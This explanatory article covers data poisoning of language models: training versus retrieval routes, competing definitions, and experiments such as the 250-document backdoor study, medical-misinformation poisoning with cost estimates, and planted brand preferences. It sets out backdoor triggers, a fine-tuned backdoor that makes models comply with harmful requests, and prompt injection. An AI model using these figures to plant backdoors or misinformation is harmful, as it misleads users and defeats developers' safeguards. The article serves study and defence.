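# Data poisoning: research demonstrations and malicious campaigns

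## How text on the web reaches a chatbot's answers

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions with a large language model, a program that generates text using patterns learned from a very large body of existing text. Much of that text comes from the public web. Most chatbots can also search the web while they answer. A web page can therefore influence an answer either because the developer trained the model on it or because the chatbot found it while searching.

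People who want to mislead chatbot users can do so through training or through search. Data poisoning is the deliberate contamination of the material a model learns from. The other method is to plant web pages for chatbots to find when they search. Both can lead a chatbot to repeat the same false claim, but they differ in how quickly the claim appears and who can remove it.

The following example traces a harmless false claim along the two routes. Suppose that on 2 November 2026 a local-history website publishes a page claiming that bakers in the village of Ostley Fen invented the square doughnut in 1911. The village does not exist, and no other site mentions it.

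### The training route

Crawling is using software to visit websites automatically and gather their data. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, has archived parts of the web since 2007 and gives the archive away. Its crawler can discover pages by following links from other sites. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the crawler generally takes a random selection of a site's pages and obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should not visit.

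Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the latest crawl, run between 6 and 19 November, saved 2.20 billion pages, including 767.9 million addresses the crawler had never visited before. The archive went online on 23 November. Common Crawl says it knows of more than a trillion pages, so a month's crawl covers roughly one in 450 of them. The doughnut page could be in the public archive three weeks after publication, but if no other site links to it, the crawler may never find it.

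Missing one archive does not keep a page out of training, because developers have other suppliers. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, covers the model Claude Opus 5. Anthropic trained it on more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a model handles text). The sources include:

- Common Crawl and other public datasets;
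- pages that Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, collected between March 2024 and July 2026;
- licensed and other private datasets;
- conversations that users allowed Anthropic to use;
- text that other AI models generated.

The last two items allow a claim to arrive second-hand. If a chatbot repeats the doughnut story to a user, its answer may later end up in another model's training data.

Before training, the developer filters the text it has collected. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that aggregate personal information among the material the company removes. False claims are not on the list and would be much harder to detect automatically. A spam filter would probably not remove a tidy page of false local history.

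Developers also remove duplicates, which limits the gain from publishing the same text many times, but how much depends on where they look for copies. FineWeb, a public training corpus made from Common Crawl, holds more than 15 trillion tokens in its English part alone. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million articles by state media outlets from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so an article that stayed online could be included again from a later crawl and gain weight in the corpus. Removing duplicates across the whole collection would have left 58 million of those articles.

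The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of learning. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next token. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The training software then calculates a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is about 4.6 if that probability was 1% and about 0.7 if it was 50%. The software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process across the whole corpus.

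So when the training text runs "bakers in Ostley Fen invented the square", the adjustment makes "doughnut" a little more probable in that position. The page leaves a tiny change across a great many weights, not a stored copy, and training on other pages then reinforces or cancels that change. A 1,000-token page is about one part in 15 billion of a corpus the size of English FineWeb. A single mention of an obscure village will most likely have no effect that a user could notice. Repetition makes a noticeable effect more likely, as does the absence of any text that contradicts the claim.

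A model fresh from pretraining does little more than continue text. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, turns it into an assistant. Developers often use the broader term post-training, which also covers training on ratings of the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) describes the aim for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the company's written statement of values. This kind of fine-tuning mainly shapes how the model answers, when it declines and what tone it takes. Nobody checks each detail the model learned in pretraining, so a false one can remain after fine-tuning.

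### How long training takes

Developers publish a cutoff, the date at which a model's knowledge ends, and the time from cutoff to release gives a fair idea of how long web text takes to reach a chatbot's answers. The dates for two Claude models come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. For GPT-6 Astra, the cutoff comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the announcement date from LLM Reference, a directory of models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, a model card (a short technical description), to 2 September 2026.

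| Model | Cutoff | Release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | four to five months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | two to three months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | four months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 (date of card) | five to six months |

A new model does not always have newer knowledge. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but based on the company's *Models overview*, the model appears to have the same June cutoff as its predecessor. A page published in July 2026 would have been too late for both models.

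Knowledge cutoffs are also imprecise. Google DeepMind warns that Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge of some subjects may end in January 2025, more than a year before its official cutoff. Claude Opus 5 has a listed cutoff of May 2026, but Anthropic's summary mentions some data from as late as July, the month in which the model went on sale in the EU. A page published a few months after a model's cutoff could therefore still be in its training data.

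If the doughnut page is crawled in mid-November 2026, the earliest possible date, these intervals suggest that a model trained on it would be released between January and May 2027. This assumes that the crawler samples the page, the filters keep it, and it affects the model enough to matter.

### The retrieval route

Retrieval is looking up pages or documents while answering a question. When a user asks where the square doughnut comes from, the chatbot turns the question into one or more search queries and sends them to a search engine. It opens some of the results, places their text in its context window, which is the text the model can read while writing that answer, and then writes a summary. Claude Fable 5.1 has a context window of a million tokens, enough for hundreds of ordinary web pages. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, and the next user's conversation starts without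 the doughnut page.

The delay here is the time a search engine takes to index the page. This may take hours for a site that the search engine visits often. A new site with no links pointing to it may take much longer or never be indexed. Once the doughnut page is indexed, it has no competition. A search for "Ostley Fen" returns that page or nothing, and a chatbot that finds only one result may well summarise it.

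Li and colleagues used questions about territorial disputes to test whether retrieved pages change a model's answers or whether the model relies on what it learned in training. When the system retrieved articles from a country's state media, its answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with the English-language articles, which those outlets write for foreign readers. This is good evidence that retrieved text can change an answer without changing the model's weights. However, the test only concerns what happens once the system has the articles, and a planted page on the open web must first appear in the search results.

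The crawlers that collect text for training and for search are often separate programs. Known Agents' *What is CCBot?*, an entry in a directory of crawlers, classifies Common Crawl's bot as a collector of training data that does not directly affect whether a site shows up in chatbot searches. Text from a site that blocks this bot may therefore still reach a chatbot's answers through search.

### Whether the reader can see the source

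A chatbot that has searched the web usually shows links to the pages it used. The user who asked about doughnuts can click, find a single page on a local-history site, and see that the claim has little support. Links protect users only modestly, because few people open them and the chatbot's summary can present a site's claim as fact, but they give investigators a starting point.

An answer from the model's weights comes with no such trail. The model has no record of which pages shaped a given sentence, and if a user asks for a source, it may offer a plausible one that had nothing to do with its training. Outsiders cannot easily check either. *Claude Opus 5*, a review by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group that grades developers' training summaries, found that Anthropic names no individual dataset except Common Crawl. It gave the summary 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness.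 The lab's *GPT-5.5* review makes the same criticism of OpenAI's list of large public datasets. Anyone can search Common Crawl's index for the doughnut page, but finding it there would show only that developers could have used it.

The distinction between training and live search matters when tracing how a false claim reached a chatbot. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg describes planting texts about an invented illness, which chatbots then repeated. She attributes the result mainly to Common Crawl and training, but also mentions live internet access. According to the interview, chatbots picked up even the blog posts "immediately". If that means days or weeks, search is the more likely explanation, because training takes months.

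Asking a chatbot the same question with web search on and then off helps show whether a false story comes from retrieval or from the model's weights. Anthropic, for example, lets an organisation's administrator disable search for its models. If the doughnut story disappears when search is off, it was coming from retrieval. If it remains, it probably came from the weights, unless the question itself suggested it. A model asked which village invented the square doughnut in 1911 may answer as if the premise were true.

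### Whether deleting the page removes the claim

Suppose the history site takes its page down on 1 December 2026. On the retrieval route, the page's effect fades once search engines drop it from their indexes and any stored copies expire. Other sites that have repeated the story in the meantime will continue to spread it, so deleting the page early works better than deleting it late.

Deleting a page may do nothing to remove its text from training data. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), writes that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. Skrenta adds that an empty search result reflects how Common Crawl generates its indexes, not what it stores. The Atlantic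 had reported in November 2025 that material from publishers who had requested removal was still available. According to Search Engine Land, Skrenta denied that Common Crawl had misled them. The dispute is over how candid the organisation was, since Skrenta's own account confirms that the old files remain unchanged.

A developer who downloads the November archive in early 2027 will get the doughnut page weeks after its author deleted it, and a model trained on that archive may not learn the claim until months after the deletion. The claim may also last. Anthropic has committed not to retire Claude Fable 5.1 before September 2027, a year after its release, and whatever its weights hold will remain in use for as long as people use the model.

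### Who can correct it

When a chatbot repeats a false claim from a page it found by searching the web, the site's owner can correct the page, the search engine can rank it lower, and the chatbot's developer can exclude the site. Anyone interested in the subject can also publish a more accurate page, which future searches may find alongside the false one.

Only someone with control over the model can correct a claim in the weights. The developer can clean the data and train a new model, which is slow and expensive, or fine-tune the existing one on corrected examples. It can also leave the weights unchanged and supply the correct information as text each time the model runs. Willison (2026) reproduces such a notice for Claude Fable 5. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to the model for some weeks because of US export controls. The training data ends before these events, so the notice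 describes them and includes a statement that the model has no other knowledge of them. Such notices work for a handful of known facts, but not for planted claims that the developer has not yet discovered.

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Copies then run on other people's machines, and a correction reaches a copy only if its operator installs it.

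## What counts as data poisoning

Most security researchers would call the doughnut story data poisoning only if someone had planted it to influence a model and it had reached the chatbot through training. Other people use the term for any planted falsehood that appears in a chatbot's answer. The definition affects what an investigator has to prove and what a developer has to fix.

### The NIST definition

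*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. The report is the 2025 edition of a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Anyone who writes a page that ends up in a training corpus controls that small part of it, so an adversary doesn't have to break into a developer's computers. NIST uses a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks on the model itself, such as altering its weights and offering the tampered copy for download.

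The taxonomy divides poisoning by what the adversary wants to achieve. Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything, so people can no longer rely on it. Developers can usually detect this because the model's scores on ordinary performance tests fall. Targeted poisoning changes the model's output for a few chosen inputs. For example, a model might credit Ostley Fen with the square doughnut but otherwise behave normally, and it would pass almost any general test. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

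In backdoor poisoning, an adversary poisons the training data so that the model learns a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Someone must later give the trained model the trigger, so users who never type the phrase will see nothing wrong.

People who want to mislead the public will mostly be interested in targeted poisoning, since a chatbot that was wrong about everything would soon lose its users. The boundary between targeted poisoning and backdoors is less clear for language models than for the image classifiers on which researchers first studied backdoors. One of NIST's examples of targeted poisoning is a language model that summarises text incorrectly whenever a query contains a particular trigger word, which could just as well be called a backdoor.

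### How other definitions differ

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, has a looser definition. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* defines poisoning as manipulating pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases, but its examples also include unverified training data and users who unknowingly give a system sensitive information. This breadth suits a developer working through a checklist, because the same checks catch attacks and accidents, but it is less helpful for deciding whether an attack took place.

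The word "embedding" makes OWASP's definition ambiguous. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, and many retrieval systems use embeddings to find passages relevant to a question. The definition could therefore include documents that a chatbot only looks up. But the same 2025 list has a separate entry, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, for problems in retrieval systems. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* shows that the 2026 list also keeps the two entries separate.

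The US nonprofit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI. Its entry *Poison Training Data* describes adversaries who modify data or its labels to embed a vulnerability that a trigger activates later, which is close to NIST's backdoor poisoning. Read strictly, MITRE's definition would leave out a planted false fact that needs no trigger. A separate entry, *Publish Poisoned Datasets*, covers releasing poisoned data publicly, whether or not it reaches a victim's system.

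The definition in the EU's AI Act is closer to NIST's. Article 15, in the text at artificialintelligenceact.eu, uses "data poisoning" for attacks that try to manipulate the training data set. It lists deceptive inputs and attacks on pre-trained components separately.

### From spam filters to language models

The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006, according to Vassilev and colleagues. In it, Perdisci and colleagues targeted Polygraph, a program that learned to recognise worms (malicious software that spreads by itself) from suspicious network traffic. They generated fake suspicious traffic, which caused the program to learn the wrong signs of a worm. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter by writing spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked more genuine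 mail. Both were availability attacks by researchers who knew in detail how their target worked.

In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users corrupted it in less than 24 hours and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter in their favour. In a third case, someone submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. VirusTotal then misclassified that family. These systems all continued to learn after release, so an attacker could study the live product and then feed it bad data. Someone who targets a large language model's pretraining doesn't get such quick feedback.

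BadNets, a 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues, introduced backdoors. The researchers added a small patch to some of the images used to train a classifier and changed those images' labels. The classifier learned to link the patch with the wrong label, and then misclassified any image that contained it.

Labels were an obstacle in many early attacks, because the attacker could often supply an example but couldn't control how the system's owner labelled it. When a language model is pretrained, the correct answer is the next token, so whoever writes a page supplies both the example and the answer. Developers also collect text from so many sources that no single organisation controls them all. Later training stages are exposed too, because fine-tuning examples and ratings of answers may come from many contributors. Controlled experiments are needed to determine how much planted text it takes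 to change a model's behaviour.

The term broadened as the attacks spread. OWASP titled an earlier entry, *LLM03*, "Training Data Poisoning". By 2025 it had changed the title to "Data and Model Poisoning", which it kept in the list it published on 4 August 2026 (date from Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). According to a summary by the security vendor Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now also includes the subversion of fine-tuning.

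### Four tests for a suspected case

The NIST definition can be turned into questions that a reviewer can ask about a real case.

1. Was the act deliberate? Someone must have chosen to add or alter the content. A contract, an internal message or an admission can settle this. Without one, a reviewer has to infer it from the pattern of publication.
2. Did it aim at a model? The person must have wanted to change how a model behaves, in a way that its developer did not choose. The second condition excludes developers' own fine-tuning.
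3. Did the content reach training data? Publication alone is not enough. A copy in FineWeb is better evidence than one in Common Crawl's archive, which developers filter before using.
4. Did the model's behaviour change? The best evidence is a comparison between two models, one trained with the content and one without. Outsiders can rarely arrange that for a commercial chatbot, and a false answer may have come from search.

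A case that passes the first three tests is data poisoning. The fourth test determines whether the poisoning worked. If someone tried to get content into training data but nobody can show that it got there, the accurate term is "attempted data poisoning". If it is also unclear whether the person meant to affect models, a reviewer should say only that poisoning is suspected.

The second test needs care when researchers poison their own model. They choose the data themselves, but the experiment still counts as data poisoning because they are playing an adversary whom a real developer would want to keep out. Auditors may insert canaries, which are made-up, easily recognised examples, into training data to measure how much of it a model will reproduce. If the developer has agreed to this, it is a privacy test rather than data poisoning.

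### Boundary cases

The table applies the first three tests to cases people often confuse with data poisoning. "Not required" means the act can work without touching training data.

| Case | Deliberate? | Aimed at a model? | In training data? | Suitable name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake on a web page | No | No | Often | Error in the corpus |
| Test questions that developers collect by accident | No | No | Yes | Benchmark contamination |
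| Text in a page that gives a chatbot orders | Yes | Yes | Not required | Prompt injection |
| A false page for chatbots to find by searching | Yes | Yes | Not required | Retrieval poisoning |
| An accurate product page written for chatbots to cite | Yes | Yes | Not required | Generative engine optimization (GEO) |
| Mass publication meant for crawlers and search engines | Yes | Yes | Often unknown | LLM grooming |
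| Propaganda written for people | Yes | No | Often | Propaganda in the corpus |
| Images that an artist alters to disrupt training | Yes | Yes | If a developer uses them | Data poisoning |

#### Errors and leaked test questions

A model can learn accidental errors in its training data as easily as deliberate falsehoods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) attributes unwanted changes in a model's outputs to both adversarial and non-adversarial factors in that data.

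NIST leaves accidental flaws out of its taxonomy. A developer who wants a clean corpus may treat them the same as poisoning, but an investigator who finds only a misprint has no culprit to look for. Satire can also mislead a model. Although its falsehoods are deliberate, they are meant for human readers, so it fails the second test.

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions with known answers that developers use to compare models, can leak into training data. If people discuss the questions online and a crawler collects the discussion, a model may score well by remembering the answers. This is normally an accident. A developer who added the answers on purpose would be cheating, but this would not be data poisoning because the developer is not an adversary of its own model. It would be data poisoning if a data supplier added the answers without telling the developer.

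#### Prompt injection and retrieval poisoning

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material that should contain only information. The attacker may type them directly or, in indirect prompt injection, put them in a web page or document that the model will read for someone else. NIST calls the ability to alter such material "resource control" and distinguishes it from control of training data.

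If the doughnut page contained an instruction for chatbots to recommend a particular bakery, that would be prompt injection. The claim about 1911 isn't an instruction, so planting it for chatbots to find by searching would be retrieval poisoning instead.

Official catalogues do not clearly separate false information from malicious instructions in retrieved documents. Vassilev and colleagues place the poisoning of a retrieval system's document collection under indirect prompt injection. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* entry covers both false information and malicious instructions (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents). The distinction is still useful to a defender because software can look for commands in a retrieved page and remove them, but a false sentence about village history looks like a true one.

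Neither attack changes the model's weights, but Invicti points out that an injection stored in a chatbot's long-term memory or a document collection can affect every later session that reads it. A false answer that persists for weeks therefore doesn't prove that the training data was poisoned.

#### GEO and LLM grooming

Companies have long adjusted their websites to rank higher in search results. With generative engine optimization (GEO), they also write and place content so that chatbots will cite or repeat it. Much of this is harmless. A manufacturer that clearly states its product's dimensions under its own name makes chatbots' answers more accurate. It makes sense to call the practice retrieval poisoning when the content is false or hides who is behind it, for example when a company writes its own "independent" review. Some cases in between will be disputed, such as a flattering but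 accurate comparison that omits the better competitors.

LLM grooming is the mass publication of material meant to enter language models' training data or search results. The term describes the publisher's method and aim, whichever route the material takes. The same article might appear in a chatbot's search results this week, which would be retrieval poisoning, and in another model's training corpus next year, which would be data poisoning. If crawlers and search engines ignored the article, the publisher would have attempted both without success.

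#### Propaganda written for people

State media outlets publish for people, but their articles also enter training data in bulk, as Li and colleagues showed with their count in FineWeb. These articles can influence a model without anyone having planned it, so their presence is not evidence of data poisoning. It would be data poisoning if an outlet began to publish material mainly for models to absorb. Evidence of that would have to come from the outlet's conduct, because the articles themselves might look much the same.

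### Why malice is not required

The artists in the table are protecting their own work. Vassilev and colleagues describe open-source data poisoning tools designed to help artists defend their copyright, and warn that people with malicious intent could use the same tools to do harm. An artist who uses one is an adversary only in the technical sense of working against the model developer's aims.

Summaries of the standard definitions sometimes add malicious intent. Indusface's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, a security vendor's explanation of the OWASP entry, attributes the attack to "malicious actors". OWASP mentions such people among its examples, but its defining sentence does not specify who manipulates the data or why. NIST's glossary gives "malicious training data" as an example of what an adversary might insert, but reading that as a requirement of ill will would be a mistake,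 given how the report treats the artists' tools.

A demonstration and a campaign can therefore consist of the same act. A researcher might publish the doughnut story to find out whether models learn it, and a bakery might pay for an identical page to attract customers. If a developer trains on both pages, both are data poisoning, and the model learns the same thing from each. They differ in purpose and in conduct that gives evidence of it, such as whether the person records the plan in advance, reports the result and takes the page down.

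Researchers' work can count as data poisoning even if their intentions are good, but the label alone does not show that they did anything wrong. Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a disease, bixonimania, to expose a weakness, but this put false medical text where patients could find it. Classifying her work as data poisoning does not answer the ethical question of whether it was justified.

### The narrow and the broad usage

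NIST, the EU's AI Act and the OWASP AI Exchange (a separate OWASP guide to AI security) reserve the term "data poisoning" for attacks on training data. The Exchange's contents list, as reproduced by the certification body EXIN, puts data poisoning under development threats and tampering with retrieved material under runtime threats. Some vendors agree. Bitdefender's *What is AI poisoning* treats the difference between attacks on training and attacks on a finished model as the key distinction.

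Other vendors use the term more broadly. Promptfoo's *Defending Against Data Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* applies it to pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* calls the focus on training "two stages short". Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* extends "model poisoning" to malicious inputs given to a model already in use. Journalists often use the term broadly too, since they can see a chatbot's false answer but seldom what caused it.

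Specialists also use the term somewhat inconsistently. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* concerns content that an AI agent (a system that can act using software tools) retrieves while working. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) lists "RAG system poisoning" among the main risks to retrieval systems.

The broad usage has advantages. Dangerous advice from a chatbot is just as harmful to the user whether it came from training data or a search result. Most organisations buy access to a model and connect it to their own documents, so the part they can protect is the document collection. A definition limited to training might lead them to think that poisoning is only the developer's problem.

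The main problem with the broad usage is that it confuses people about the remedy. Suppose a shop's chatbot quotes a nonexistent refund policy because someone planted a document containing it. Staff who hear that this is data poisoning may conclude that they need a new model, when deleting the document would solve the problem. The broad usage also encourages people to misread research. An experiment that gets a false claim into search results within a day provides no evidence of how easily a model learns the claim in training, and findings about training are of little use for understanding search.

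The narrow usage avoids these mistakes, but it requires evidence that outsiders usually lack. A strict reviewer may have to leave a serious case unclassified for a long time. People may also take "this is not data poisoning" to mean "this is not a problem".

The narrow usage is better for judging individual cases because it specifies how the content reached the model, and therefore who can fix the problem. While the route is unknown, "planted content" is a safe description if there is evidence that someone planted it. With that evidence, an investigator can warn users and ask for corrections without knowing whether the content reached a training corpus.

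## What controlled experiments have shown

In a controlled experiment, researchers train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text with poisoned documents mixed in. They keep other conditions as similar as possible and give both models the same prompts. If the models' answers differ in the same way over several runs, the poison is the likely cause. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison for a commercial chatbot because they don't train it themselves. The experimental models stay in the laboratory, so the public doesn't rely on their answers.

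Pretraining a model from scratch most closely reproduces what a developer does, but it is expensive, so many teams instead continue training a finished model on poisoned text. The planted material may then make up a large part of the training data at that stage, whereas it would be a tiny part of a corpus collected from the web. Such experiments show what a model can learn, but they are weak evidence of how much text an attacker would need to plant.

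### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage soon requires an unrealistic amount of poisoned text. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough, whatever the size of the corpus. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

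The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data, they also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much text, which made eight combinations. For each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus. They ran every setup from three random starting points, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

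The poisoned documents taught a backdoor that was supposed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but otherwise write normally. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, without first turning the model into an assistant. They used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average negative logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens in a text. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. According to Anthropic, the team tested each model on 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

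The attack worked at all four model sizes with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but did not work with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet the backdoor was about as strong in both and appeared at a similar stage of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% of the 12 billion used to train the 600-million-parameter model. The result changed little even though the poisoned share differed by a factor of about 22.

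A second experiment used a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when many arrived in the same batch, the group of texts processed before each adjustment of the weights. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour, which would help explain why the count matters more than the share.

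Once the German backdoor worked almost every time, the team continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. In these experiments, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose weights Meta publishes, and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the Llama experiment, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how often the backdoor worked. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests and performed about as well as before on standard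 tests.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the demonstrated backdoors only made models produce gibberish, and that these models were much smaller than frontier models. It argues that the result makes poisoning more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

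### Why the result does not carry over to false claims

The 250-document experiment doesn't support the idea that 250 web pages are enough to make a chatbot lie, though news of the result can easily give that impression.

When a developer doubles the amount of clean text, almost none of the new pages contain the trigger, so they do little to cancel what the model learned about it. This is probably why dilution had so little effect. More clean text would also do little to correct the claim about the square doughnut of Ostley Fen, since no true page about the village exists. A false claim about vaccines is different, because doubling the clean text also doubles the number of accurate pages about vaccines, and each of them pushes the model's weights away from the claim.

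A backdoor that produces gibberish harms only users whose prompts contain the trigger, and they notice at once. A planted false claim can reach anyone who asks about the subject, and it may look like any other answer. The false claim is more useful to a propagandist or an advertiser, but the attacker has to overcome whatever else the model has learned about the subject.

### Medical misinformation

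In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated an attack on The Pile, a public training dataset. They replaced a small share of the text with AI-generated medical misinformation and trained models on the result. The Pile includes a large amount of medical literature, so the training data also contained true claims that conflicted with the false ones.

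In the two articles cited here, the smallest share of misinformation tested is 0.001% of the training tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* includes a passage from the study that gives this as one million of 100 billion tokens, or 2,000 articles of false information about vaccines. Harmful content in the model's output increased by 4.8%. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports that more than 10% of answers contained wrong information when misinformation was 0.01% of the data, and that more than 7% of answers were harmful when it was 0.001%. The 4.8% and 7% figures are not directly comparable, because the first is an increase and the second is a proportion of answers.

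These effects are serious for medical advice, but most answers did not become harmful. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the 4.8% increase was in responses to adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out bad behaviour. The rate could be lower for ordinary questions from patients.

The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use to test medical models. This is expected with targeted poisoning, because the benchmarks cover a broad field and the false text concerned only a small part of it. Alber and colleagues detected the damage by having clinicians read passages from the models without knowing which model had written them. The team also built an automatic check that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about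 four in five of its warnings were correct.

The text was cheap to produce. According to Futurism, the team generated 150,000 articles within 24 hours. Kowatek quotes the team's estimate that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. That covers writing the articles but not getting them into a developer's corpus.

The abstract of the study by Eric Oermann's team describes a simulated attack on a dataset, so the study is not a case of poisoning a commercial chatbot. An account by NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann, the senior researcher, works as a neurosurgeon, could give the impression that the team poisoned GPT-4 and Llama 2, because it describes them as injecting misinformation into "the most popular LLMs".

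### The number of documents or their share

Alber and colleagues' estimate of 40,000 articles for Llama 2 assumes that an attacker must poison the same share of a larger corpus. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, 20 times the 100 billion in the experiment, and 40,000 articles is 20 times 2,000. If the number of articles matters, rather than their share, as in the backdoor study, 2,000 might be enough. Alber and colleagues didn't train a model of that size to test this.

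Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran a partial test using brand preferences in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and added short texts to the training data that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the favoured company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time.

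The researchers set the poison as a share of the corpus, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the amount of poison can be calculated. The table shows two of the five model sizes. The shift is the difference from a clean model of the same size, before fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
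| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

Similar amounts of planted text had similar effects even though the share differed by a factor of ten. When the share was the same, at 0.01%, the larger model received about 11 times as much planted text and shifted almost twice as far. This suggests that the amount can matter more than the share for some biases without a trigger. The evidence is not decisive, because the models also differed in size, and the shift levelled off at around 20 points, which would make the last two rows look alike anyway. Direct comparisons of the two companies may also be rare in ordinary web text, so there may have been little text to counter the planted preference.

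The share does matter for general damage, which NIST calls availability poisoning. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They define the damage Δ as the poisoned model's perplexity divided by the clean model's, minus one. In their runs it approximately followed a power law,

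Δ ≈ C × ε^a,

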